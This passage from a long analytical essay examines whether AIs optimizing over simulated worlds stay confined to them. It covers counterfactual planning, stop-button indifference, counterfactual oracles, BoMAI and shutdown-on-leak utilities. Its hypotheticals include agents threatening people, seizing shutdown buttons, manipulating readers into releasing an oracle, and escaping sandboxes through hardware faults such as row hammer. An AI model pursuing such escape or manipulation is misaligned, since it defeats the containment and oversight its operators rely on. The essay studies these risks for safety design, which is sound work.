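| Open the drawer | 40% | 58% | 34% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 62% | 74% |
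| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4% | 72% | 32% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8% | 78% | 40% |

The policy became far better at both eggplant tasks but no better at closing the drawer, even though its training in the world model hadn't included any of the four test tasks. When the researchers trained it again from an image of that drawer, it closed the real one every time but generally became worse at the other tasks.

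Other robot experiments have produced smaller gains. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), the world model predicts touch as well as vision. Training in it raised one policy's average success rate on four real tasks from 59.1% to 67.5%, and training in an improved version raised it to 70.8%. With the improved version, a weaker policy's average rose from 11.2% to 19.1%, but it never succeeded at two of the tasks.

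Part of the difference comes from how faithfully the model responds to the robot's actions. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compares two world models, using the same starting policy and training budget for each. Policies improved with the more responsive model had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher on four real tasks. Each rate comes from only 25 trials, so the lead is three to six extra successes per task. The same model led on all four tasks, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

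The physical arm put an eggplant in a sink because the researchers sent the network's output to the arm's motors. The policy therefore has at least a disposition to move real eggplants. The training algorithm compared only imagined videos, and no result from the real sink affected the score. The experiment gives no evidence that the policy also has a reason to move real eggplants, but it can't rule one out, because a network that aimed to put eggplants in sinks, real or imagined, would have earned the same scores.

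If the network were completely indifferent, every action would earn the same reward. When all eight attempts in a group earn the same reward, each attempt's score, which is its reward minus the average, is zero. The network then has nothing to learn from, and Sharma and colleagues discard such groups. A reward that was the same for every action would therefore leave the arm doing whatever it did before, rather than teach it to keep still.

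Sharma and colleagues also recorded about 100 real attempts per task and used them to correct the world model. A policy trained in the corrected model closed the real drawer 95% of the time. From then on, the arm's real actions affected the model in which later policies were trained. The algorithm rewards only imagined attempts, so no policy was rewarded for influencing the recordings. But an AI that planned across several rounds of training and wanted high virtual scores in later ones would have an instrumental reason to act in reality, because it could make recordings that led to an easier model. Sharma and colleagues mention a simpler danger, that a policy may exploit hallucinated physics, meaning regularities that exist only in the generated video. They recommend rigorous checks before such a policy is used where safety matters.

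### The program plans in a false world and acts in the true one

A robot policy usually stays fixed after training, but Holtman's agents make a new plan at every step. They are designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving. Each time, the agent adds its latest observation to a record, and a learning system uses the record to predict how the world responds to actions. The agent then builds a *planning world* from these predictions, the current situation and a reward function. It works out which policy would earn the most reward there, and performs that policy's next action in the real world.

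Holtman proposes that designers deliberately make the planning world inaccurate in specific ways, which he calls *counterfactual planning*. In his simplest example, the planning world ends after a fixed number of steps, although the real world goes on. If the firm's AI ran a real bridge and planned only ten years ahead, it would never pay for rustproofing that first makes a difference in the twentieth winter. Holtman offers the short horizon as a safety feature, since the agent never develops new capabilities that would take longer than that to become worthwhile.

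Another of his agents has a stop button that works in reality but does nothing in the planning world. Even if the agent predicts that somebody will press the button tomorrow, it plans to keep working afterward, so it gains nothing directly by guarding the button. When somebody presses the real button, a separate part of the program overrides the plan and stops the agent.

Holtman's most detailed case concerns a terminal through which people can replace the agent's reward function. The agent starts with a function that pays one point per paperclip, and it has two options. It can make 10 paperclips. Or it can use the terminal to install a new function that pays 10^10000 points per step whatever happens. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next step. With an accurate planning world, the options are worth

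paperclips: at most 10 + 10γ,
new function: 0 + γ × 10^10000.

The agent installs the new function, and it would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. To prevent this, Holtman changes the planning world so that the current function also scores every later step. Installing the new function then scores nothing at the first step and brings no advantage at the next, so the agent makes paperclips. But the agent replans at every step, so when people install a better function, it uses that function from then on, even though no earlier plan accounted for that possibility.

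Holtman calls an agent indifferent to a feature of the planning world, such as the terminal's future signal, if replacing that feature with anything else would leave the agent's expected utility unchanged. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a closely related aim called "effective disbelief", in which the agent behaves as if certain events could never happen but doesn't have to believe this. Holtman's agent could likewise be indifferent even if its learning system correctly predicted that the real button works, as long as the program left this fact out of the planning world.

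Holtman distinguishes between an agent in the planning world and an agent in the real world. Only the first has the reward function. The second performs the actions that the plan specifies, and no part of the program calculates how much reward it will lose when somebody presses the button. Holtman therefore rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see that the real button could keep it from its reward and would disable it, because this objection treats the two agents as one.

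This reply works for the button but not for all of the agent's other actions. Suppose a mechanic rewires the real paperclip machine so that its levers work in reverse. The new observations enter the record, the planning world changes to match, and the agent pulls the other lever. Its choices depend on what happens to real paperclips, through a model that the learning system keeps accurate. For practical purposes, it has a reason to make real paperclips but only a disposition to leave the real button alone. The AI that designs bridges in a toy world is indifferent to far more, because nobody has to correct its simulated river when the real river changes.

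Holtman gives examples of the trouble this can cause. The agent may threaten people to get their help making paperclips. The people in the planning world are models of real people, so they may give in more readily if the agent first blocks their way to the button. This gives the agent an indirect reason to seize a button it regards as useless. It may also take the terminal apart for scrap metal, since it can use the steel and is indifferent to the terminal's signal. Holtman suggests keeping the terminal far from the factory and making sure the agent has metal nearby that is easier to get.

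### One policy serves both the model and reality

Holtman's program separates planning from acting. A firm might instead run a single AI on both simulated and real bridges, with sensor readings in the same format, so that the AI can't tell which kind it is controlling. Suppose its objective counts only simulated bridges. Let p be its credence, or degree of belief, that the present bridge is simulated, and let V(a) be the virtual score it expects from command a if it is. If the bridge is real, every command scores 0. Then

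EU(a) = p × V(a) + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V(a).

Suppose the wind is rising, and tightening the cables would score 0.9 in the simulation while holding them would score 0.7. If p is 0.5, the options are worth 0.45 and 0.35. If the AI is 99.9% sure that the bridge is real, p is 0.001 and they are worth 0.0009 and 0.0007. Multiplying both scores by the same positive number never changes which is higher, so the AI tightens the cables whenever p is above zero. The options tie only when p is zero, and the choice then depends again on the order of a list.

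The AI has a reason to send the command because the bridge might be simulated, but it has no reason to want the real cables tighter. If an electrician had reversed the real motors but not the simulated ones, the AI would still send "tighten" even if it knew about the change, and the real cables would go slack. Trained models that believe they are in a test could be in a similar position.

This argument works only if the AI values all real outcomes equally. Suppose the firm charges the AI 0.0003 for electricity each time it tightens real cables. When p is one half, the charge does not change its choice. When p is 0.001, tightening is worth about 0.0006 and holding 0.0007, so the AI does not tighten the cables. The more confident the AI is that it is in reality, the smaller the charge needed to change its behaviour.

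The argument also requires that the AI's commands can't influence p. Suppose an odd command would lead the operators to take the AI off the real bridge and put it back in the simulation. If the objective also counts later runs, the AI has an instrumental reason to send that command to the real bridge.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the same structure to get honest answers from an AI that may be much cleverer than its users. An *oracle* is an AI whose only actions are answers to questions. If it is rewarded for correctly predicting a company's profit next year, it could choose a forecast that comes true because investors believe it. The paper also assumes, pessimistically, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle from its confinement, and that this release would give it the highest possible reward.

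The simplest precaution is to switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer. It then has no motive to manipulate its readers, but it also has no motive to give a useful answer. The *counterfactual oracle* restores that motive by means of a lottery. Usually, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally, an *erasure* takes place. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the company's results, compares them with the forecast and pays the reward. In symbols,

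reward = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S(F, o) is the score for answering o when the true figure turns out to be F.

Suppose erasures happen 1 time in 100. Answer A, an honest forecast, would score 0.9 if nobody read it. Answer B would score only 0.6 unread, but if people read it, their reaction would make it come true. The expected rewards are

A: 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.009,
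B: 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.006.

The oracle gives answer A, but an oracle that was always rewarded for accuracy would prefer B. If A scored 0.9 whether or not people read it, and B scored 1 when read and 0.6 when erased, B would be worth 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.996 to that oracle. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from B being self-fulfilling, because B fulfils itself only when people read it. For the counterfactual oracle, A is worth one and a half times as much as B, even if the chance of erasure is one in a million. In 99 cases out of 100, people read the answer that the oracle chose for the case in which they don't.

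The scoring rule must also reward honest forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest expected score when the forecast equals the expected figure. A common example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)², where F is the forecast and o is the outcome. If the profit is equally likely to be 10 or 20, a forecast of 15 has an expected score of −25, while a forecast of 10 has an expected score of −50. With such a rule, the oracle reports the profit it would expect if nobody read its forecast.

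Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people read it, a company earned 70% of its undisturbed profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where the forecast was erased unread, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the cases where people read the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 undisturbed got a forecast of 6 and then earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The forecast was wrong because the counterfactual oracle predicts what a company would earn if nobody read the forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would have come exactly true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts could learn to announce it.

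The design restricts what people can ask. They can ask whether a medical treatment works only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure, because otherwise the automatic system would have no result to check. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle when they lose the first one's answer, because the first oracle could predict this and forecast a world in which they act on the second oracle's answer.

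Holtman's version of this oracle needs no real erasures. In its planning world, people always see a blank screen, so the oracle picks the answer that best predicts what would happen in that case. In reality, people read every answer, so the learning system never observes what they do when they see a blank screen and must learn this some other way. The random erasures in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design provide this information. Holtman suggests that the system could instead learn from past occasions when people got answers to unrelated questions, which told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would.

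Unlike the bridge AI, a counterfactual oracle has an objective about the real world, since its score depends on a real company's profit. It is indifferent only to what happens after people read its answer. If publishing answer A would start a panic and bankrupt the company, the oracle would still give answer A. It has a reason to answer and is disposed to give the same answer when people are reading, but it has no reason to bring about anything that follows.

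### People copy the design

In the firm's original plan, people build the bridge from the AI's file for their own reasons. The AI has a reason to find the design and a disposition to leave it where they can read it, but neither a reason nor a disposition to build a bridge. The builders also take on the risk of any hazard hidden in the design, so it is worth checking formally before deployment.

This holds only if the score is final before anyone copies the design. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's second proposal, the score comes later. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, and people always read its choice. For example, it might have to name the company on a list whose shares will do best over the next week. It earns 1 if its choice comes first and 0 if its choice comes last. If investors buy whatever it names, its best answer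 may be the company whose price they can most easily push up. The oracle therefore has a reason to affect the real world through its readers, and the only protection is that the list contains no dangerous answer.

In another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, a funder asks an oracle which research project is most likely to succeed. The funder pays for the project the oracle picks and for another drawn at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its pick does than the random one. People carry out the oracle's answer, as they would with a bridge design, but here the oracle's reward depends on how they carry it out and how they judge the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, it could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

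The same problem arises if they divide a question between two oracles. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. If they can't check the first half before they receive the second, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both oracles released.

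The bridge firm could unintentionally create a similar arrangement. Suppose the AI produces a thousand designs that all score 1 in the simulation, and the engineers build the three they like best. At this point the AI's objective is still virtual, and the engineers' taste affects only which bridges exist. If the firm then retrains the AI to produce more designs like those three, the engineers' approval becomes part of the score. An AI that pursues this new score has a reason to care how real people react to its drawings, even though the bridges themselves are still tested only on a simulated river.

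## Whether the search for good policies discovers the outside world

On the fully abstract reading, the bridge AI has nothing to gain from the machine in the firm's basement. But it still has to find out how designs fare on the abstract river, which it can do only by running a simulation on a real machine. A commenter under Mennen's post argued that this could be enough to make the AI take the physical world into account.

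Suppose a full run of a hundred simulated years takes an hour. Testing a million designs would then take 114 years, so the AI looks for shortcuts. It proposes a simplified model, such as a formula that predicts the sway of the deck from its span and the wind speed, and keeps the model if a few runs of the simulation confirm its predictions. The commenter expected any capable AI to optimize over a toy world in roughly this way, and warned that the search could turn up a *joint model*, which contains both the toy world and our physical world. In this model, the river is a program on a machine in a basement that has a power supply, a lift and staff.

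The joint model is false of the abstract river, which isn't in a basement, but the AI tests the model on a machine that is. For example, reading one row of a memory chip very many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a fault called *row hammer*. The joint model could predict that a design that makes the simulation look up one panel of the deck millions of times will change the recorded strength of another panel. A model of the river alone predicts no change. If the AI submits such a design and the other panel changes, the joint model has predicted the result correctly and the river model has not, even though the river model is the one that is true of the abstract river.

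The AI's objective V(v) has not changed, but its estimate of P(v | a) has. It now expects events in the basement to affect the river, so it has an instrumental reason to cause some of them.

### Description length and the price of an anomaly

According to the commenter, a toy world is safe if and only if its description is shorter than a description of the physical world and the toy world together. The *description length* of a model, K, is the number of bits in the shortest program that generates its predictions. Like AIXI, the AI might start by giving each model a probability proportional to 2^(−K), so that every extra bit halves the probability. This is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

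Suppose the model confined to the river, the *toy-only model*, is 50 bits shorter than the joint model, so the odds start at 2^50 to 1 in its favour. Suppose a virtual cell then flips against the river's rules. To keep the toy-only model, the AI must add an exception that records when and where the flip happened. Picking out one occasion from about a million takes 20 bits, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. If the joint model predicts the flip, it needs no exception, so each such anomaly reduces the toy-only model's lead by 20 bits.

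| Anomalies that only the joint model predicts | Lead of the toy-only model | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 bits | About 1.1 quadrillion to 1 for the toy-only model |
| 1 | 30 bits | About 1.1 billion to 1 for the toy-only model |
| 2 | 10 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the toy-only model |
| 3 | −10 bits | 1,024 to 1 for the joint model |

Three flipped cells reverse the ranking, but many real faults would count for much less. If a cosmic ray flips a bit at random, the joint model can't predict when, so it needs an exception nearly as long as the toy-only model's. The joint model has an advantage only when the faults follow a pattern it predicts, such as a flip whenever the lift starts. The AI could also add a short rule to the toy-only model, for instance that cells next to a heavily used cell sometimes flip. This rule adds to the model's length only once, however many flips follow, and it doesn't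 refer to a basement or a chip.

The commenter's condition could fail, because a model of both the toy world and our universe doesn't have to describe the toy world separately if our universe already accounts for it. The firm's simulation contains a great deal of survey data, and in principle a model of our world could generate that data from the laws of physics and an address that says where the surveyors measured. The condition is more likely to hold for the Game of Life on an empty grid, because its rule fits in a few lines and our physics doesn't. The more a simulation borrows from our world, the less a model of the simulation alone saves in length over the joint model. That borrowing also makes the simulation's bridges worth copying in the real world.

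The firm would have trouble measuring this lead, because K depends on the programming language. Theorists often ignore this dependence, since a fixed-length translator can convert programs from one general-purpose language to another. But a translator can easily be longer than 50 bits, so a toy world that meets the condition in one language may fail it in another.

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study how to simplify the virtual worlds used to test AI agents before deployment, because accurate ones often take too much computing. They find a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, so no single world model is best in every respect. One of their procedures builds models that show the limits of what an agent can learn. A firm could use such a result to choose what its virtual river reveals by design, but this would not help with leaks, which are influences that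 the design leaves out.

### Fixing the AI's picture in advance

One reply to the commenter was that designers could hard-code the AI's *ontology*, the list of the kinds of things its models may include. The bridge AI's models might contain steel, water, wind and gravel, but never a computer. The commenter answered that this would make the optimization problem intractable, meaning it would take impossibly long to solve, and that the power of intelligence comes from searching through possible hypotheses.

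That is convincing if the alternative is to run the full simulation for every design. But the AI could also search freely among formulas about steel and water, though it would miss any shortcut that needs other terms. The commenter didn't think a strong and feasible agent could work within such limits, but gave no proof. In practice, enforcing the limits may be the harder part, because engineers can choose the inputs and outputs of a neural network like Dreamer 4's world model, but they don't specify what the numbers inside it represent.

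### Giving the outside world a probability of zero

cousin_it's proposal of 2011 goes further, because his AI starts with a prior on which the sandbox universe is all that exists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives a hypothesis h after evidence e the probability

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

If P(h) is zero, the result is zero for any evidence the AI considers possible. As a reply in the thread put it, such an AI will never believe in the outside world, whatever it sees.

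Another participant objected that the AI would then treat everything it encountered as part of the sandbox. It might break out while believing it was only using an odd hidden property of its own universe, much as we use quantum mechanics without supposing that we have left ours. cousin_it answered that this confuses two priors. One is the belief that "the universe I observe is all that exists", which would indeed accommodate any leak, but which he had no idea how to encode. His own prior specifies one mathematical structure and assigns zero probability to weird properties.

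That answers the objection, but it leaves the program without a defined response when a cell flips against the rules. The only hypothesis it allows gives the flip a probability of zero, so P(e) is zero and applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero. The designers have to specify what happens next. The AI could halt, or it could ignore the observation and keep calculating from the rules. A reply in the thread suggested that the AI could start in a universe that is empty except for its own machinery and know the complete initial state with certainty, so it would not need theories about what it sees. Such an AI has to calculate everything from the rules, which prevents the leak but also rules out the shortcuts that make the search feasible.

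An AI that does use shortcuts can exploit a leak without believing in an outside world. A participant pointed out that physicists' theories include many things nobody observes directly, and that an AI could likewise use something resembling the outside world as a mathematical convenience while denying that it exists. For example, the operators might extend the run whenever they see a certain striking pattern of virtual gravel on their monitor. The AI might record, as a fact about gravel, that the pattern is followed by extra years on the river, and lay it whenever it wants more time. If the operators' habits changed, the AI would adjust the gravel to match. It would then have an instrumental reason to affect real people while assigning zero probability to their existence.

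An AI with the strict prior can still form a fairly accurate picture of our world. One participant imagined an AI in the Game of Life that notices a violation of the rules caused by a cosmic ray. It concludes that the grid is far larger than it had thought, and that most of it is simulating another universe, in which a computer runs the AI's small patch. The AI still believes that only the Game of Life exists. Another participant doubted that a single violation would be enough evidence for a whole universe. The arithmetic above supports that doubt, since a random flip barely changes the odds.

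An agent's prior also doesn't constrain other agents it builds. A participant in the thread worried that the sandboxed AI would build helpers with different priors, which could work out where they were and overthrow it. Mennen saw a similar danger in copying designs from the toy world to the real one. A bridge's control system that works out for itself what sort of world it is in would learn the physics of the toy river during testing and behave sensibly. On a real bridge, the same system might notice people it could manipulate and computers it could hack. Mennen suggested keeping agents out of the designs, finding a reliable way to detect them, or allowing only agents that also direct their efforts only at the toy world.

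### Making the hardware keep to the rules

The joint model can win only if the machine departs from the toy world's rules, so the designers could try to prevent such departures. A participant in the 2011 thread suggested computing every cell twice, or n times, and halting if the results disagree.

If a machine gets one cell update in 10^15 wrong, a single copy would make about 1,000 errors in a run of 10^18 updates. If two copies fail independently, the chance that both get the same update wrong is 10^(−30), so the chance of an undetected error in the whole run is about one in a trillion. But the two copies would disagree roughly 2,000 times, and the run would halt each time. With three copies and a majority vote, the machine can correct most errors and carry on, and the chance that two copies ever fail on the same update is about three in a trillion.

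These figures assume that faults occur independently. Cosmic ray faults are more or less independent, but row hammer faults aren't, because the program's own activity causes them. If two identical machines run the same design with the same memory layout, the same bit could flip in both, and comparing their outputs would not reveal the fault. Using different chips and memory layouts would reduce this risk. The AI's search also makes such faults more likely, since a design that produces a useful fault gets a high score and the AI then tries similar designs.

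Mennen hoped that error correction would prevent leaks, but another commenter under his post expected theoretically isolated systems to leak once somebody built them. The commenter's example was quantum cryptography, which was perfectly secure in theory. The first devices used several particles where the theory assumed one, so an eavesdropper could intercept some of them. Running such a device three times and taking a vote wouldn't have helped, because it was built to use several particles every time.

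A hardware fault may make any AI malfunction, but an AI that optimizes over a toy world also relies on faultless hardware for its evidence that the toy world is all there is. So unreliable hardware doesn't threaten every AI quite equally, although a reply in the 2011 thread played down the problem by saying it does.

### The circuit that picked up radio

The commenter who doubted the isolation also cited an experiment in which a search found a leak without using any hypotheses. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to produce an *oscillator*, a circuit whose voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Layzell wanted a circuit with ten transistors and no capacitor.

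Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which tests a population of candidates, keeps the better ones and combines them to make new candidates. For each candidate, a computer set the switches on a special circuit board to form a physical circuit, sampled its output 20 times over about two milliseconds, and scored it. In early trials Layzell had rewarded only oscillation, but a random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so the algorithm had no better candidates to keep. He therefore also gave points for a strong output signal, even if it was only noise.

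Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, by amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. These signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to pass. The printed tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a very high electrical resistance. When somebody brought a hand near one of the non-oscillating circuits, its output voltage often rose.

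Some of the evolved circuits depended on their surroundings in other ways. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope Layzell was measuring them with was plugged in, because current escaped to earth through it. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The algorithm only kept whatever scored well in that room, so circuits could depend on the equipment there without having any beliefs about it.

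Mennen said that this story was part of what motivated his post. If the algorithm had tested its circuits in a computer model, it wouldn't have produced a radio receiver, because the model wouldn't have included the signals from nearby computers. Bird and Layzell reach the same conclusion, although they, unlike Mennen, wanted machines to develop new kinds of sensors. They argue that this is practically impossible in simulation, because the programmer has to specify in advance every way a sensor can respond to its environment.

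"The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors" identifies three properties that a device needs in order to develop new sensors. It must be in the physical world, its parts must have no fixed roles, and the parts must be sensitive to many kinds of outside influence. A computer running a simulation is in the physical world, but its designers make each transistor act as a switch that is fully on or off, and shield it from most disturbances. The evolved circuits had neither constraint. The radio therefore shows how readily a search exploits a leak when there is one, but it is weak evidence that ordinary computers have enough leaks to exploit. Row hammer is better evidence because it occurs in standard memory chips.

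Testing in a model can also reject designs that work in the physical world. When the researchers simulated the working oscillators, with all the stray capacitance they expected to find in the physical circuit, the oscillators failed to oscillate. Swapping the transistors in a typical physical oscillator for nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. A search in simulation would have missed these circuits, although an engineer who wants a design that works in any room might not want them.

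### Occam's razor on the side of isolation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an AI inside a computation would probably never take seriously the idea that its actions affect the world outside it. They discuss imitation learners, which are systems that learn to predict what a person would do. Yudkowsky had suggested that a very good predictor might contain a goal-directed part that decides what to think about, and that this part would, if it could, take complete control of humanity to devote all available resources to making an accurate prediction. Cohen and Hutter call this part the subagent and compare two models it could have of its own actions.

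In Model N, an action affects only the computation under way, and the model covers nothing after the computation ends. In Model M, an action changes the state of a particular computer on Earth, which can affect other things on Earth through side channels (unintended physical effects such as radio emissions). Both models fit the subagent's experience as long as none of its actions has had a visible effect outside the computation. Model N is simpler, so by Occam's razor the subagent adopts it and then has no reason to look for side channels. The subagent is also very unlikely to discover one by accident, because manufacturers work hard to make computers behave as specified under normal activity.

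Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M requires an extra rule, even if the subagent already has to understand Earth, including the computer it runs on, in order to predict people. Earth includes only the action that the subagent actually takes, but to choose between actions, the subagent needs a model that also covers the ones it won't take. Model M therefore needs a rule for altering the state of that computer to match each action under consideration, and the physics of Earth doesn't supply one. In Model N, the action is a variable that the subagent can set.

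In Demski and Garrabrant's view, an embedded agent must reason about itself as just another physical system. Cohen and Hutter argue that a model with inputs and outputs isn't a philosophical mistake, because any agent that compares actions needs one. Even if they are right, the problem Demski and Garrabrant describe may remain. A rule that connects actions to a physical computer makes Model M longer, but only by a finite number of bits, so enough evidence can outweigh the added length.

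The argument from simplicity is in one respect stronger for the bridge AI than for the subagent. The subagent already knows about Earth, so its two models differ only in the connecting rule. The bridge AI may know only its river, in which case the joint model must also include the physics of our world. If the river-only model is 50 bits simpler, the AI gives the joint model a probability of about 10^(−15). Even if a break-in would raise the AI's score by 0.3 under the joint model, the expected gain is below 10^(−15), which is too small to justify even one extra computing step.

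The argument is weakest on the first discovery of a side channel. Cohen and Hutter consider a subagent that would have to look for a side channel, and normal activity that would rarely find one by chance. But an AI that tests millions of strange designs may not count as normal activity, and Layzell's algorithm found the radio signals without looking for them. If blind search produces a few anomalies that form a pattern, Model N no longer fits the AI's evidence, and its simplicity alone isn't enough reason to keep it. The argument also requires that the AI not care about anything after the computation ends. If the bridge AI's objective also counts later runs, Model N leaves out something the AI cares about.

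### An agent that infers the outside world and leaves it alone

An AI that knows about the outside world might still have no use for it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents a design for such an agent, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). BoMAI's objective isn't virtual, because its reward comes from a real person, but the design raises the same question of what the agent's search will lead it to believe.

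BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. It works in episodes and tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when the rewards it tries to maximize are already final. The paper accepts that a sufficiently advanced agent in this room would infer that the outside world exists.

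The rewards are final only as numbers in the computer's memory, so BoMAI might consider whether it could trick the operator into doing something after leaving the room that leads somebody to tamper with those numbers. It has to choose between a model in which its reward is what the operator enters and one in which its reward is what the memory holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit its experience equally well.

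To favour the harmless model, Cohen and colleagues penalize memory. Each candidate model is a program that works in two phases. While it predicts the events of an episode, it may use only ℓ cells of working memory for new calculations. Between episodes it may use as many as it likes. The model's prior probability is proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

A model in which only the room matters during an episode can freeze the rest of the world and update it afterwards. If a model instead lets actions affect the outside world, which then affects the same episode's rewards, it has to simulate those outside events before it can predict the rewards, and that should take more cells. If it takes 50 more, the penalty is a factor of 2^50 when β is one half, and 10^150 when β is one thousandth.

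BoMAI always plans with its most probable model. A model is *benign* if an episode's rewards don't depend on any outside events that result from BoMAI's actions in that episode. According to the main safety theorem, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI's most probable model is benign in every episode from some point on. Other theorems show that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes, but less and less often.

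The proof needs several assumptions. The true environment must be among the models that BoMAI considers, so BoMAI must simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, and the paper acknowledges that nobody could run such a program. Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign must use more memory than the true one. As evidence that larger environments take more memory to model, the paper reports that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard. No information must leave the room while the door is closed, and the computer must not have been tampered with. The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe, so BoMAI might plan with a dangerous model for a long time first.

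Even with a benign model, BoMAI still has an interest in what happens inside the room, including what the operator believes. It therefore has a reason to give convincing answers, but a reason to give correct ones only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues think people can safely try out fixes for this failure, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal.

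The result would no longer follow if the room had a leak, meaning that something BoMAI does could disturb equipment outside the room and thereby change a reward in the same episode. An accurate model of the world would then include that influence, so the true model wouldn't be benign. But the proof assumes that every accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true model. That assumption would be false, because the true model can't use more memory than itself, and a smaller β wouldn't fix this. The simplest accurate model might then be one from which the AI could learn how to use the leak.

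## Designs that make the AI shut down when it detects the outside world

The safeguards described so far work only if no information about the outside world leaks to the AI, or if the AI draws no useful conclusions from a leak. Armstrong's design for an AI in a virtual world accounts for possible leaks by giving the AI a reason to switch itself off when it notices one.

### Two hypotheses about flipped bits

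Armstrong's AI weighs two hypotheses about its model of the virtual machine:

H1: the model is exactly right about the virtual world.
H2: random bits in the virtual world sometimes flip.

The AI can detect our world without having any concept of it. H2 contains nothing about operators or basements, but a program that runs correctly always follows its rules, so a flipped bit means that something in our world has interfered with it.

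The AI also has a shutdown button, which sends people a signal and ends the virtual world, including the AI. If T is the time step at which it presses the button, the AI maximizes

u* = r^T × ((u | H1) + (2 | H2)).

The term (u | H1) is the ordinary virtual objective, such as the bridge's score between 0 and 1, and it counts only if H1 is true. The term (2 | H2) equals 2 if H2 is true, whatever the bridge's score. The factor r^T, with r slightly below 1, reduces the total slightly for each step the AI waits before pressing the button. If the AI never presses it, the total shrinks to zero, so it also has to press the button to be rewarded for a finished bridge.

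Suppose r is 0.999 and the AI has a design that scores 0.6. It expects another 100 steps of work to raise the score to 0.9, but waiting that long multiplies the total by about 0.905. If the AI is certain of H1, pressing now is worth 0.6 and waiting about 0.81, so it keeps working. If it gives H2 a probability of 0.6, pressing now is worth 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.44 and waiting about 1.41, so it stops. The AI stops whenever it gives H2 a probability above about 0.53. Replacing the 2 with 20 would lower that threshold to about 0.10. Armstrong thought the exact definition of u* could probably be improved.

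This utility function takes away the AI's reason to exploit a leak for a better score. There is a leak to exploit only if H2 is true, and in that case the score doesn't count. If the AI finds that it can do things its model can't explain, that is also evidence for H2, and therefore a reason to stop.

This works only if H1 refers to a fixed set of rules. An AI that is allowed to change its model to fit a patterned leak could keep believing the model is exact and use the leak to build better bridges.

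### How sure the AI has to be

Armstrong also worked out a version with rewards on every turn, which shows how strongly the AI must suspect outside influence before it shuts down. W is the virtual world running exactly by its rules, and W' is the same world with the possibility of random outside influences. The AI earns a reward between a and 1 for each turn it keeps running, where a is between 0 and 1. If it shuts down in W', it gets a reward R'. If it shuts down in W, it gets nothing more. A reward t turns away counts for γ^t of its value, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

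Let f(p) = (1 − p)/p, which is the odds in favour of W when W' has probability p. Armstrong's Theorem 1 covers any two probabilities q < p for which

f(p)/f(q) < 1 − γ.

It states that some reward function of this kind makes the AI shut down whenever the probability of W' is above p and keeps it running whenever that probability is below q.

The proof consists of finding a suitable R'. Suppose first that W' has probability p. Shutting down now is worth pR'. Waiting is most tempting if the AI will learn the truth by the next turn. In W' it then shuts down one turn late and gets γR'. In W it carries on and earns at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). So the AI is sure to shut down if

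pR' > pγR' + (1 − p)/(1 − γ),

which rearranges to R' > f(p)/(1 − γ)².

Now suppose W' has probability q. The AI should carry on even if it earns only the minimum and never learns anything more. Carrying on is then worth (1 − q) × a/(1 − γ), and shutting down is worth qR'. The AI is sure to carry on if

R' < a × f(q)/(1 − γ).

A value of R' that meets both conditions exists if f(p)/f(q) < a(1 − γ). The designers can set a as close to 1 as they like, which gives the condition in the theorem.

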